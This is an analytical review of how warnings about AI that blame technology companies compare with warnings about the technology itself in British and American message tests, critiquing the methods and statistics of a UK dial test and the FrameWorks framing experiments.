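# Blaming the companies: how arguments against Big Tech perform in public tests of AI risk messages

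## What the corporate argument says and how messages are tested

A message test is a study that shows people one or more arguments and records how they respond. Political campaigns use such tests to choose slogans and advertisements. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners, pollsters and researchers in Britain and the United States used them to test warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). They often wanted to know whether people respond more to a warning about the companies that build AI or to a warning about the technology itself.

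Many Americans are worried about AI. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Eight in ten wanted the US government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). A week earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

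Answers like these do not settle what a campaigner should say. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found majorities who think AI is advancing too quickly, but a question about pace does not show whom or what respondents blame. They may be thinking of an executive trying to raise the share price or of a machine that nobody can switch off.

### Two framings, and three claims inside one of them

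A corporate framing locates the danger of AI in the motives, power, conduct or haste of the companies that build it. A technology framing locates the danger in what AI systems can do or might become, whoever builds them. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, played recordings of both kinds to British listeners for the research group Diffusion, with funding from the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic body. In one recording, listeners hear that "global corporations want to replace UK workers with AI, pocketing the profits", and in another that "AI could surpass human intelligence, outpace our ability to govern it". A rough test for telling the framings apart is whether the argument would still apply if a public laboratory had built the same system. The fear of a machine beyond control would still apply, but the complaint about pocketed profits would not.

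Real messages often combine criticism of companies with warnings about AI itself. Stone's case for an independent regulator opens with the systems that keep the country running, such as railways and water mains. It then criticizes large companies that "want to bolt risky AI tools" onto the systems behind wages, pensions and doctors' appointments, and goes on to describe the harm a powerful machine does when unchecked. If such a message scores well, nobody can tell from the score whether people responded to the criticism of the companies or the warning about the machine.

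The corporate argument combines three claims. The mildest is that AI companies put profit first, which few people would deny of any company. A stronger one is that self-regulation will fail because these companies cannot be trusted to set and enforce their own safety rules. The third is that they are racing recklessly, each cutting corners for fear that a rival will get there first. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A profit-seeking firm may be careful because accidents are expensive, and scrupulous people in a non-profit laboratory may still race if they expect that somebody worse will win if they don't. The claims also have different remedies. Requiring companies to pay writers and artists for training material addresses the complaint about profit, and outside inspection addresses the one about self-regulation, but addressing the race requires limits that bind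 all the competitors at once, including foreign ones.

Tests often combine the claims in a single statement. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns against "double-barreled" questions, which ask people to judge more than one thing at a time. "AI companies are racing for profit and can't be trusted to regulate themselves" asks about at least three things, and if 80% agreed, they could be people who accept every part or people who simply dislike the companies. Pew's February 2026 survey, reported in *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), comes closer to isolating the claim about trust. It measured confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" separately from confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. But "develop and use" covers supermarkets with chatbots as well as frontier laboratories.

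### Populism, left and right

Much of the interest in corporate framing comes from the hope that its populism will appeal across party lines. Populism is the view that politics is a conflict between ordinary people and a corrupt or self-serving elite, but the left and right identify that elite differently. Left-wing populists blame concentrated wealth, meaning billionaires, monopolies and shareholders, who they say take the gains and leave workers with the costs. Right-wing populists more often blame a cultural or political class, such as officials, broadcasters and academics, who they say look down on ordinary people and do favours for their friends. The heads of AI companies can fit either description because they are very rich and usually well connected.

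Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, makes the right-wing form of the argument, warning that AI could "crush the working class". AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns*, citing ABC's reporting, quotes him as saying, "I'm a capitalist. This is not capitalism. This is corporatism and crony capitalism." Bannon objects to wealth that depends on government favour, while a left populist might object to any large fortune, however it was made. A simpler grievance underlies both objections. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily observed that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners, judging by the last 20 years of technology.

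Some writers go further and treat populism as the natural way to talk about AI. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, grants that arguments setting humans against machines have philosophical merit but says they have "limited political salience". It recommends populism versus institutionalism as the better frame for American politics, and cites local campaigns against data centres that bring progressives and Trump voters together. These campaigns are some evidence for that frame, though people who fight a data centre may care more about their electricity bills than about corporate power. Politicians do seem to see an opportunity. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes lawmakers of both parties warning that a handful of companies hold unprecedented concentrations of capital,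 information and political power.

People who share an anger at the companies may still want different remedies. A left populist's obvious answer is a stronger regulator, but that gives more power to officials, whom a right populist also resents. A message could therefore score equally well with both even though they disagree about what to do next.

### Four instruments

The simplest way to test a message is a statement rating, in which respondents read a sentence or short paragraph and say how much they agree with it or how convincing they find it, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings are cheap and good at identifying messages that people strongly dislike. They are less good at measuring belief, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Pew Research Center notes that this tendency, known as acquiescence bias, is greater among less educated and less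 informed respondents. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* examines the same problem in surveys that ask, for instance, whether people agree that 9/11 was a conspiracy by global elites. A statement that billionaires are rigging AI for their own benefit is similar in form, so some of the agreement with it is probably due to acquiescence bias.

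Another problem with persuasiveness ratings is that they measure how convincing people find a message, not how much it changes their views. Suppose a hundred people who already think AI companies should not mark their own homework hear a message saying so. Some like the line and others find it stale, so their ratings average 75 out of 100, but none of them changes their view. A duller message about a less familiar danger might average only 55 with the same audience, yet persuade ten of them of something they did not believe before.

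In a dial test, listeners turn a dial or move a slider while a recording plays, so a campaigner can see at which phrase the line rises or falls. Stone used a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and asked for a separate, considered rating after each recording. It is harder to tell why the line moved. When some listeners' dials dropped during the passage about corporations replacing workers, Stone concluded that they were objecting to the prospect and not to the message. That may well be right, but a listener who hates what is happening and one who hates the advert would both turn the dial down. An analyst who treats every rise as approval and every fall as a sign that the message portrayed its villain effectively could never identify a bad message. Stone also describes the scale both as a measure of persuasiveness and as a measure of support or opposition, which are different questions.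 And because campaign messages usually end on the remedy, a late rise may reflect approval of the remedy and have little to do with whoever was blamed earlier.

A forced-choice question asks respondents which of two opposed statements is closer to their view. Pew Research Center prefers a choice between alternatives over agree-disagree items, but the result depends heavily on the rival statement. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When the question said "the war on terrorism" instead of "foreign policy", only 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism.

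Stone's survey included a forced choice of this kind, between "strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure" and trusting companies to innovate responsibly without more rules. British adults chose the laws by 85% to 10%. This shows a strong preference for laws over self-regulation, but it is weaker evidence of how strong laws would fare against a more appealing alternative, such as faster medical treatment. People who distrust the companies but doubt that any law would work had no option that matched their view, and many of them presumably chose the laws.

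Only a randomised test measures change directly. In the ideal version, which the messaging adviser Anat Shenker-Osorio describes in *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight*, a large control group sees something unrelated to politics, each of the other groups sees one message, and then everybody answers the same questions. Because people are assigned at random, the groups should be alike in everything except the message. If 50% of the control group favour a new AI law and 54% of a message group do, the treatment effect is 4 points. The test would correctly show an effect of zero for the homework line above.

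Such a test still cannot show which words made the difference unless the researchers also test versions that differ only in those words. It cannot show that the effect lasts unless someone surveys the same people again later. A common mistake is to conclude that a corporate message beat a technology message because the first beat the control group by a clear margin and the second narrowly failed to. That conclusion requires a direct comparison between the two message groups, which takes a lot of participants.

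### How many people a comparison needs

When a poll splits its sample in half to compare two messages, the margin of error on the difference is twice the margin for the whole sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error on a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*), or 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. If half of those people see one message and half see another, each group of 500 has a margin of 4.4 points. The margin on the difference between the groups combines both errors and is 1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or 6.2 points.

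A single message rarely shifts answers by more than a few points, so many real differences will fall within that margin of error. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 2,100 people in each group. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (McDonald and Hanmer, 2023) makes the general point that comparing separate groups reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Questioning the same people before and after a message takes fewer respondents, but people who answer the same question twice with an argument in between can guess what the researcher hopes to see.

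Claims about left and right need even larger samples. If each half of the sample has 500 people, including 150 Republicans, the margin of error on the difference between two messages among Republicans is about 11 points. The margin for comparing that difference with the one among an equal number of Democrats is about 16 points.

Published margins also tend to be wider than the simple formula gives, because pollsters count some answers more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population. Stone reports ±2.7 points on a base of 2,774, where the formula gives ±1.9. CBS News (2026) reported the same ±2.7 for a survey of 2,064 US adults about AI, where the formula gives ±2.2. These margins do not account for errors caused by badly worded questions.

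### The dispute over tests inside surveys

Campaign professionals disagree about whether a randomised test inside a survey predicts anything outside it. Companies that sell such tests are confident that it does. *Rapid Message Testing*, a product page from Grow Progress, an American testing company whose listed clients include unions and the Democratic Party, likens the firm's method to clinical drug trials. Elsewhere on its site, in *Research & Insights*, the company dismisses focus groups because they "measure reaction, not persuasion". That distinction is sound, and it counts against ratings and dials too, but Grow Progress sells the alternative. The comparison with drug trials is also too generous to the product, because trial patients take roughly the same pill as later patients, whereas survey respondents see an advertisement in conditions that hardly any voter will share.

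That gap is central to Shenker-Osorio's complaint about "Pollingism", her term for Democratic strategists' reliance on in-survey results like those the firm Blue Rose Research produces. Survey respondents have to pay attention, while real voters are scrolling or cooking. Respondents also see the message only once, with no opponent answering it, and testers don't usually ask whether they believe the claim or would repeat it to a friend. This last omission could matter a good deal for corporate framing, since one reason to name a villain is that people retell stories that have one.

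Her examples are weaker than her list of defects. She points to the 2004 attack on John Kerry's war record, which tested badly at first and did its damage through repetition. She also cites "critical race theory", a phrase that meant nothing to Virginia voters when they first heard it but helped a Republican win the governorship in 2021. She chose both cases after the results were known, and neither has a control group. She does not reject testing, but she uses it to improve how a campaign argues, not to decide what it stands for. She cites her own team's experiments when they support her. She also sells messaging advice, so this side has a commercial interest too.

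Some research supports using surveys to compare messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared effects within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation, and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A message that changes survey answers more than another will therefore tend to change behaviour more too. The finding does not by itself show how a message performs when people are not paying attention or an opponent replies.

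AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a study in which 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public tried to predict the results of a randomised test. Both groups did little better than guessing, so professional instinct is not an obvious substitute for testing. A critic of in-survey testing could reply that practitioners are skilled at predicting what works outside a survey, which the study did not measure.

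## A British dial test of messages about companies and about runaway AI

For the UK AI Compass, Stone played corporate and technology framings to the same British listeners and asked them to rate each one. Diffusion ran the survey with CPS Insights, and YouGov collected the answers online from 2,911 UK adults between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The sample deliberately included extra Black and Asian adults (250 of each) and 400 voters in marginal constituencies. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population and gave zero weight to people who would not state their ethnicity or education, which left an effective base of 2,774. Diffusion published the results in June 2026.

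The Minderoo Foundation paid for the work. Stone declares no competing interests and says the funder had no role in the design, analysis or conclusions. He also thanks two of its staff for their guidance and support, and the public summary, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, describes the survey as a partnership with the foundation. Diffusion's own interest probably matters more than the funder's. Stone wanted to provide a communication strategy for building a durable majority for "sensible AI governance". Diffusion's *What Britain Really Thinks About AI*, the invitation to a launch event at the Houses of Parliament, offered help to anyone "trying to build a real public majority for action on AI". Diffusion was looking for a message that campaigners could use, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

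### Six groups and five recordings

To see who liked which message, Stone used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who give similar patterns of answers. The analysis used respondents' attitudes to AI, such as how worried or excited they were and who they thought would benefit, and produced six groups. In the table below, Reform UK is a right-wing populist party and the Greens are on the left.

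| Group | Share of adults | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 67% are 55 or over; 31% have used AI; 83% are concerned about it; 40% would vote Reform |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% are concerned; 89% think AI is moving too fast; 28% would vote Green and 25% Reform |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 58% are excited about AI; 81% have used it; two-thirds are men |
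| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 82% have used AI; 81% are concerned; 40% would vote Green |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 83% have used AI; 42% are excited and 46% concerned |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 24% don't know whether they are excited or concerned; 34% would vote Reform |

Stone says that these groups predict how people respond to messages better than any single demographic does. But if people were grouped partly by how alarmed they are about AI, the alarmed groups will naturally rate alarming messages highly, which makes the result less impressive.

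Every respondent heard five recordings in random order, each less than a minute long. In three of them the speaker blames companies. In "Copyright", the speaker first describes British artists and writers, whose work pays their rent, then accuses "US tech firms led by billionaires" of taking that work to train AI without permission or payment. The speaker calls this robbery and wants the government to make AI companies obtain consent and pay. In "Workers", the speaker praises the people who kept the country running in factories and on docks, attacks global corporations for wanting to replace them and send the profits abroad, and asks for workers and unions to have a say. In "Independent Regulator", the message about railways and water mains, the speaker proposes giving the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, legal powers to test, audit and switch off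 unsafe systems.

In Long-term, the speaker warns about the technology itself. The speaker calls AI the most powerful technology in human history and cites experts who fear that it could surpass human intelligence, design bioweapons or trigger systems nobody can control. The speaker complains that AI is "being developed without oversight or limits" but blames nobody for this. The speaker says the government must build safeguards because we may not get another chance. In Innovation and Growth, the speaker promises faster NHS care and thriving small businesses but also asks for clear rules on the most serious threats, so listeners heard no argument against regulation in any of the recordings.

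Based on the results, Stone recommends a formula he calls "values, villain, vision", in which a campaigner begins with something people cherish, names whoever threatens it, and finishes with the rules that would put things right. The villain in his model message is "a handful of US tech billionaires". He advises politicians to save that phrase for when they need to mobilise people, and otherwise to talk about British control and investment. The copyright message comes closest to the model, but no respondent heard the model message itself.

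### Ratings after listening

In the considered ratings that respondents gave after each recording, Copyright scored 75.4 out of 100, Independent Regulator 72.7, Workers 72.2, Long-term 70.4 and Innovation and Growth 67.1. All three messages that blamed companies scored higher than Long-term, the warning about runaway AI.

Workers finished only 1.8 points ahead of Long-term, the technology warning, and 3.2 points behind Copyright, so the choice of corporate message mattered more than the choice between Workers and the technology warning. Stone gives no margin of error for the ratings, but we can make a rough estimate. His published margin of ±2.7 points for percentages is what a simple random sample of about 1,300 people would give. If the difference between one person's ratings of Workers and Long-term has a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the margin on the average difference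 is 1.96 × 25 / √1,300, or about 1.4 points. Workers' lead over Long-term is therefore probably real.

At one point Stone gives Independent Regulator's score as 70.4, which is Long-term's score, and takes it as a sign of "broad, cross-mindset agreement". Yet he calls Long-term "the argument people do not engage with".

The table below shows two figures for each group and message: the average position of the dial during the recording, then the rating afterwards.

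| Group | Copyright | Independent Regulator | Workers | Long-term | Innovation and Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 61, 84 | 59, 79 | 58, 79 | 54, 77 | 65, 61 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 61, 83 | 60, 77 | 59, 77 | 54, 71 | 64, 66 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 60, 73 | 59, 72 | 58, 73 | 53, 71 | 64, 69 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 60, 73 | 61, 73 | 59, 70 | 55, 70 | 64, 70 |
| Market Optimists | 62, 70 | 61, 69 | 60, 65 | 55, 68 | 66, 75 |
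| Uncertain Middle | 61, 66 | 59, 61 | 57, 64 | 54, 63 | 65, 60 |

The Alarmed Populists rated Long-term at 77, higher than the whole sample rated any message. They rated all four warnings between 77 and 84, and the optimistic message at 61. Their ratings depended much more on whether a message warned or reassured them than on whether a warning was about companies or machines.

Corporate framing did best among the Pragmatic Sceptics, who are well educated and lean Green. They rated Copyright 12 points and Workers 6 points above Long-term. The Disengaged Traditionalists, who lean Reform, rated all four warnings between 71 and 73. Blaming companies did not put them off, but it did almost no better than warning about the technology. Market Optimists preferred Long-term to Workers. On these figures, the corporate argument was acceptable across the political range, but its advantage over the technology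 argument was mostly on the left.

That is only indirect evidence about parties, because each group contains supporters of several. Diffusion says publicly that it has tested language that works for "Reform voter and Green voter alike", but the written report gives party scores for only one of the five recordings, Innovation and Growth. Conservative voters rated it 71.5, Labour voters 69.1 and Green voters 59.3. Stone says the Greens "actively disliked" it, though 59.3 is on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint of 50. His stronger evidence of cross-party appeal comes from a separate question about reining in billionaires.

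### What happened on the dial

The slider started at 50, and respondents had to move it at least once every two seconds. Stone reports how it moved during each recording.

The steepest climb came in Copyright. As the speaker reached "That's not progress, it's robbery", the average rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds. The blunt moral language seems to have worked, though the sentence takes only two or three seconds to say, so the climb must also cover some of the words around it, quite possibly the start of the demand that companies pay. In Independent Regulator, the big climb came some time after the criticism of the companies, when people were responding to the remedy. Between 30 and 42 seconds, as the speaker described the regulator's powers, every group rose by 11 to 18 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7.

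The Workers message had a more uneven reception. Its tribute to working people raised the dial score by 12 points in ten seconds. When the speaker turned to corporations, scores fell sharply in two groups, to 48.9 among the Disengaged Traditionalists and 47.5 among the Uncertain Middle. Both groups recovered as the speaker moved on to unions, schools and the NHS, and the whole sample finished at 68.8.

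Ten seconds in, Long-term stood at 53.9, while the other four messages were between 61.4 and 62.5. Each of the three corporate messages begins with a sentence of about 25 words on railways, artists or dockers, which takes roughly ten seconds to read aloud, so listeners had barely heard about the companies by then. Long-term goes straight to the danger. Much of its early deficit may therefore reflect only that listeners like hearing about things they already value, rather than that they respond more to a villain than to a machine.

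After that slow start, Long-term gained 12.2 points by the end of the recording, compared with 10.8 for Independent Regulator and 6.9 for Workers, although it had more room to rise. It still finished lowest, at 66.1. Stone also reports that Long-term's dial average dipped to 49.7 just after the speaker stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the 70.4 that the same people then gave it.

He emphasizes the difference between the dial and the later rating, and describes it as a substantial shift on reflection. Most of that shift arises because he compares the later rating with the recording's average, which the opening seconds lower because every dial starts at 50. From the end of the recording to the later rating, Independent Regulator rose from 72.2 to 72.7, Workers from 68.8 to 72.2 and Long-term from 66.1 to 70.4. Long-term, the one message of the three that names no culprit, gained the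 most.

Innovation and Growth fell from 68.7 to 67.1 overall, which is too small a drop to call a collapse. Stone is partly right that its broad support "collapses on reflection", because every group finished the recording at about 69 and the ratings then spread from 60 to 75. He also says that most groups ended up less persuaded than they had been while listening, but in his own group-by-group comparison, shown in the table, four of the six went up.

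### What people said in the focus groups

In April 2026 Stone moderated five online focus groups with a total of 48 participants. Four drew on the Alarmed Populists, the Uncertain Middle, the Hopeful Regulators and the Pragmatic Sceptics. The fifth consisted of women in marginal Labour seats who were thinking of leaving the party. No session was held for the Market Optimists or the Disengaged Traditionalists, the largest segment.

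Some participants openly disbelieved the warning about runaway AI. Kirstie (the names are pseudonyms) called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the fuss before the year 2000. Freya said you could "pull the plug out and it's gone", and Dionne thought it was silly to suppose that people would become prisoners of AI. All three were in the same session, so their comments are weak evidence for Stone's statement that participants across the groups rejected this framing. Millie, a university researcher, objected instead that the AI safety field concentrates on hypothetical catastrophes and neglects harms that are already happening.

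None of these people complained that the message lacked a culprit. Freya thinks the danger is not real because someone could switch the machine off, and naming the company that built it would not change her mind. Stone sensibly advises campaigners who want to talk about the distant future to start from something present, such as a local data centre or a tool the family doctor uses. This advice does not involve blaming anyone.

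Objections to Workers were also about something other than blame, in this case its patriotic opening. Yasmin, a single mother, responded to the substance at once and asked why the money was going abroad. But the opening put people off in two later sessions with mostly professional participants. Five of nine people in one session rejected it, and in the next, three gave the message the lowest possible mark. Farah, a council officer, said "it's not a message that's been written for us. It's written about us." Flora, an employment lawyer, suggested replacing the docks and factories with call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms. The passage these participants disliked had raised the dial by 12 points in the survey.

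People objected least to the Independent Regulator message, because they were already asking for something like it. Gary wanted the government to enforce labels on AI images like those on cigarette packets. Margaret did not think ministers could regulate anything on their own but wanted them to bring in experts with "the power to act for us". The only real objection was technical and came from Deepak, an engineer, who thought "audit" was the wrong idea and proposed specific safety tests, public reporting of incidents, and withdrawal of systems that had done harm.

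### Does fear without a culprit lead to resignation?

Stone thinks a warning like Long-term might fail even when people believe it, because fear leaves people resigned unless they have someone to blame, in which case they demand action.

The theory is based on the focus groups. He used a market-research technique called laddering, in which an interviewer keeps asking why something matters, to trace the chain from a concrete thing to a basic value. From the transcripts, he extracted 282 of these chains. He also classified participants by whether they thought institutions could still act on AI. Thirteen thought they could, nine thought it was too late or the system was captured, and 26 were in between.

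He then mapped the chains. Those that began with "AI", "ChatGPT" or robots doing surgery tended to lead to the idea of machines outrunning us, and then to dread, exhaustion and giving up. Those that began with the rich and powerful, or with "our books and music", led to the complaint that industry writes the rules, and then to a wish for visible action by institutions. He calls the first route the "Resignation Sink" and the second the "Sovereignty Bridge". He advises campaigners to name the culprit before the harm and never to make AI the actor because, in his view, a line like "AI is taking your job" leaves a listener with nobody to make demands of.

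The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. Stone classed people as believers in action based on what they said in the session, then found that their remarks in the same session led towards action. The resigned side consists of nine people, and as few as three mentions by two participants could put a link on the main map. Stone did the coding himself, using an AI model as a cross-check. He warns that the map is an interpretation, not a measurement, but he does not repeat that caution in the strategic advice that follows.

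The chains also do not show what causes what. People who have already given up may talk vaguely about "AI" because they see no point in working out who is responsible. To show that naming a culprit makes people less resigned, someone would have to name one to resigned people and see whether they changed. Stone cites the stronger ratings of messages about dependence on American technology as support, but those ratings come from a question about how important it is for Britain to develop its own AI, and they are not on the same scale as scores for persuasiveness.

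The survey gives mixed evidence on whether fear makes people passive. Alarmed Populists are the most frightened group, and 57% of them had signed a petition in the past year, while 45% of Market Optimists had taken no political action at all. Fear evidently does not make people passive in general. However, 88% of Alarmed Populists also think AI will mainly benefit the wealthy, so most of them may already have a culprit in mind. A study by Bauhr and Grimes, which Stone cites, found that exposing a problem without offering a remedy leads to resignation. That is a reason to include a remedy, as Long-term did.

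### The claim about the "strongest predictor"

Stone concludes that the "single strongest predictor" of success, both during a recording and afterwards, is whether a message "names specific actors, identifies concrete harms, and offers a clear remedy". Elsewhere he labels his strategic interpretations as interpretations, but he presents this one among the findings.

Showing statistically that a feature predicts how well messages do requires comparing many messages with and without it, and this test had only five. Thousands of respondents make the scores of those five messages precise, but they don't increase the number of messages. Three of the five blamed companies. There are ten ways to choose three messages out of five, so even if blaming companies made no difference, those three would take the top three places one time in ten.

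Copyright and Long-term also differ in subject, opening, harm and remedy, as well as culprit. People may have preferred Copyright because they like musicians, because theft is easy to picture, or because paying for what you use is an obviously fair solution. Stone partly acknowledges this when he says that a strong score reflects both the framing and how much people care about the issue. In the same survey, 70% had chosen restrictions on using creators' work over letting AI companies train on it. But a policy's popularity cannot be the whole explanation, because 78% backed government powers to investigate and halt risky AI, and the message asking for such powers came second.

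The meaning of "named actor" also changes from message to message. In the web edition of the report, Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the named actor in Copyright is the culprit, American technology firms, while in Independent Regulator it is the regulator. If the body that will fix the problem counts, then Long-term names an actor too, because its speaker calls on the UK Government. Stone is also inconsistent about whether Long-term follows his formula. He says that Innovation and Growth is the only recording that does not follow the values, villain, vision structure, which implies that Long-term does. Yet his recommendations use Long-term as an example of what happens without a named actor, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. If Long-term follows the formula, the formula's absence cannot explain its weakness.

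The claim fits the dial results worst. Innovation and Growth had the highest average score over the whole recording in all six groups, although Stone says it has no named actor, concrete harm or clear remedy. Listeners have little reason to turn the dial down when a recording contains no bad news, so the high average is weak evidence for the message, and Copyright and Independent Regulator had overtaken it by the end. Still, if those three features predicted real-time success, a message without them should not have had the highest average in every group.

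The test also had no control group, so it could not measure a treatment effect. Everyone heard all five recordings in random order, so four in five people heard Innovation and Growth after at least one warning. Voters who heard it first might rate it more highly.

The closest measure of changed minds is a set of policy questions that respondents answered before and after seeing what Stone calls "AI company favourability information". The lead for protecting creators over giving AI companies access to their work grew from 42 points to 52, and the lead for government oversight over voluntary safety grew from 57 to 62. But every respondent saw the information, so its effect can't be separated from that of answering a second time, which may itself make people firmer in their answers. Opposition to a national digital ID also rose 5 points, though that question is at least as much about the government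 as about AI companies.

### Could the dip in Workers ever count against it?

Stone calls the dip at the attack on global corporations "the villain section working as intended", since he thinks listeners were objecting to the prospect and not to the message. He is less consistent about the Alarmed Populists, whose dial was lower than the optimistic groups' during two other messages. He takes this as a sign of sharper concern during Independent Regulator, where their dial stood at 52.7 after 22 seconds, but as a sign of less concern during Long-term. If a low dial means dread of the thing described, then the people who turned theirs down at the mention of bioweapons and loss of control were also responding as intended, and Long-term's low dial scores don't count against it.

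The published figures allow a rough check of two of the predictions that follow from Stone's reading of Workers. The groups whose scores dipped should have marked the message down afterwards if the villain had repelled them. Instead, the Disengaged Traditionalists gave Workers their highest rating of the five, and the Uncertain Middle gave it their second highest, which supports Stone. But if the dip came from anger at the corporations' plans, the Alarmed Populists should have dipped furthest, because they have the lowest opinion of AI companies of any group. Stone singles out only the other two groups as breaking away. Perhaps those listeners had enjoyed a tribute to dockers and shopworkers and were annoyed when it turned into a political speech.

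An experiment could decide between these explanations. Half the listeners would hear Workers as it stands, half would hear it without the sentences about the corporations, and everyone would rate it at the end. If the shorter version scored higher, those sentences hurt the message, regardless of the dial readings during it.

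## Framing experiments and rankings of AI fears

Researchers in the United States have run a similar experiment, using written messages instead of recordings. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on surveys in which nearly 8,000 adults read one of 32 short texts about AI, or none. Two of the texts are nearly identical, but one blames "big corporations" and the other blames wealthy and powerful people in general. FrameWorks, a non-profit think tank that advises advocacy groups on their language, published no effect size for either text.

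Two other American studies, both with fieldwork in October 2025, asked people to compare or rate a range of AI fears. Extinction and superintelligence came near the bottom. Both lists barely covered corporate conduct, so these results are little evidence that campaigners would do better by attacking the companies instead.

### What FrameWorks tested

In its methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute dates its three waves of surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, so they began before ChatGPT's release and ended about four months after it. The institute also says that focus groups held in August 2023 helped shape the surveys, so one of the dates is probably wrong. Opinions of AI companies may have changed a good deal since the surveys.

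The survey firm Dynata recruited 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 people for the three waves, with quotas for age, sex, race, income, education and party. FrameWorks randomly assigned each person to read one text for at least 30 seconds or to read nothing. If the groups were equal, each had about 225 people.

Everyone then answered questions on five topics: bias in AI, support for policies such as independent audits, confidence that government, companies or society would reduce bias, the importance of the issue, and misconceptions such as the belief that AI needs no human input. FrameWorks averaged the answers on each topic into scores from 0 to 100 and compared each text's readers with the control group.

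The control group read nothing, so a difference from it could come from a text's argument or merely from spending half a minute reading about AI. Comparing two texts with each other would remove that problem, but FrameWorks describes no such comparisons. It also describes no correction for the number of tests. With 32 texts and five sets of questions, there are at least 160 comparisons, and about eight would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no text had any effect.

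Several texts use a corporate framing. "Critique of Status Quo", from the second wave, argues that companies can build almost anything with any data they like, while society puts their profits above the public interest. FrameWorks tested this critique alone, and two hopeful visions of well-regulated AI with and without the critique in front. This design could show what criticism of companies adds to a positive message, but FrameWorks gives no figures for the critique.

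The pair of texts in the third wave is better still, because any difference between the two groups' answers would come mainly from the choice of villain. In "Rigged system—corporations", big corporations control the technology and use it to increase their profits while ignoring the harm. In "Rigged system—general", the rich and powerful use it to keep their status and leave everyone else behind. Both texts say that Black, Brown and low-income communities suffer most, and end by calling for accountability and rules on data.

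FrameWorks published numbers only in support of its recommendations, so the missing figures do not show that these texts failed. It may have dropped a text because another one served the same purpose. Still, an organisation that advises campaigners would probably have published a strong result for blaming corporations if it had found one.

### The effects FrameWorks published

FrameWorks reports twelve effects, all on people's understanding of AI. The largest, 7.2%, came from a text explaining that biased data produce biased results. Two texts about the people who build and run AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4% and 6.2%. The surveys also asked about support for regulation, but none of the twelve effects concerns it, so these figures don't show whether any of the texts increased that support.

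The closest thing to a result about power comes from two versions of a metaphor. One says that AI echoes society's biases. The other says that the powerful have most of the control and that AI echoes their interests. Compared with the control group, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher with the first version and 6.5% higher with the second. Only the larger effect passed the 5% threshold, and FrameWorks concludes that the metaphor increases understanding when it is tied to social power.

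That conclusion needs a direct comparison between the two groups of readers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 225 is 1.96 × 20 × √(2/225), or 3.7 points. The gap of 4.75 between the two versions exceeds that margin if it is measured in points, but FrameWorks labels its figures "percent change". If that means a percentage of the control group's score, and the control group scored 65, the gap is about 3 points and falls within the margin.

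FrameWorks made the same change to a second metaphor, in which AI amplifies bias, but it didn't specify whether the amplification results came from text that mentioned power, so they cannot confirm the finding. In any case, the echo text about power never mentions a company and calls the harm unintentional, so it is poor evidence that blaming anyone works.

Even so, FrameWorks Institute recommends presenting AI as an issue of social power, and its sample message begins with "a handful of powerful companies". The evidence for this advice comes from interviews in August 2024, in which FrameWorks asked 50 people about AI before and after showing them texts. One text blamed powerful corporations, and two others blamed "the powerful in our society". The sample message closely follows one of those two but adds the companies. FrameWorks says the texts about power led people towards systemic solutions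 such as better regulation of the industry, but the interviews had no control group.

FrameWorks recommends appealing to justice, but this probably isn't indirect support for a corporate framing. The survey text about justice includes a complaint that private profits come before the public interest, but so do the texts about fairness and rights, which FrameWorks does not recommend. The complaint therefore probably did not set the justice text apart.

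FrameWorks also thinks that most people don't blame companies by default. In its account, people see technology as objective and helpful, so when something goes wrong they blame whoever misused it. If that is right, blaming companies would be a new idea to many listeners, which might make the argument more persuasive or harder to believe.

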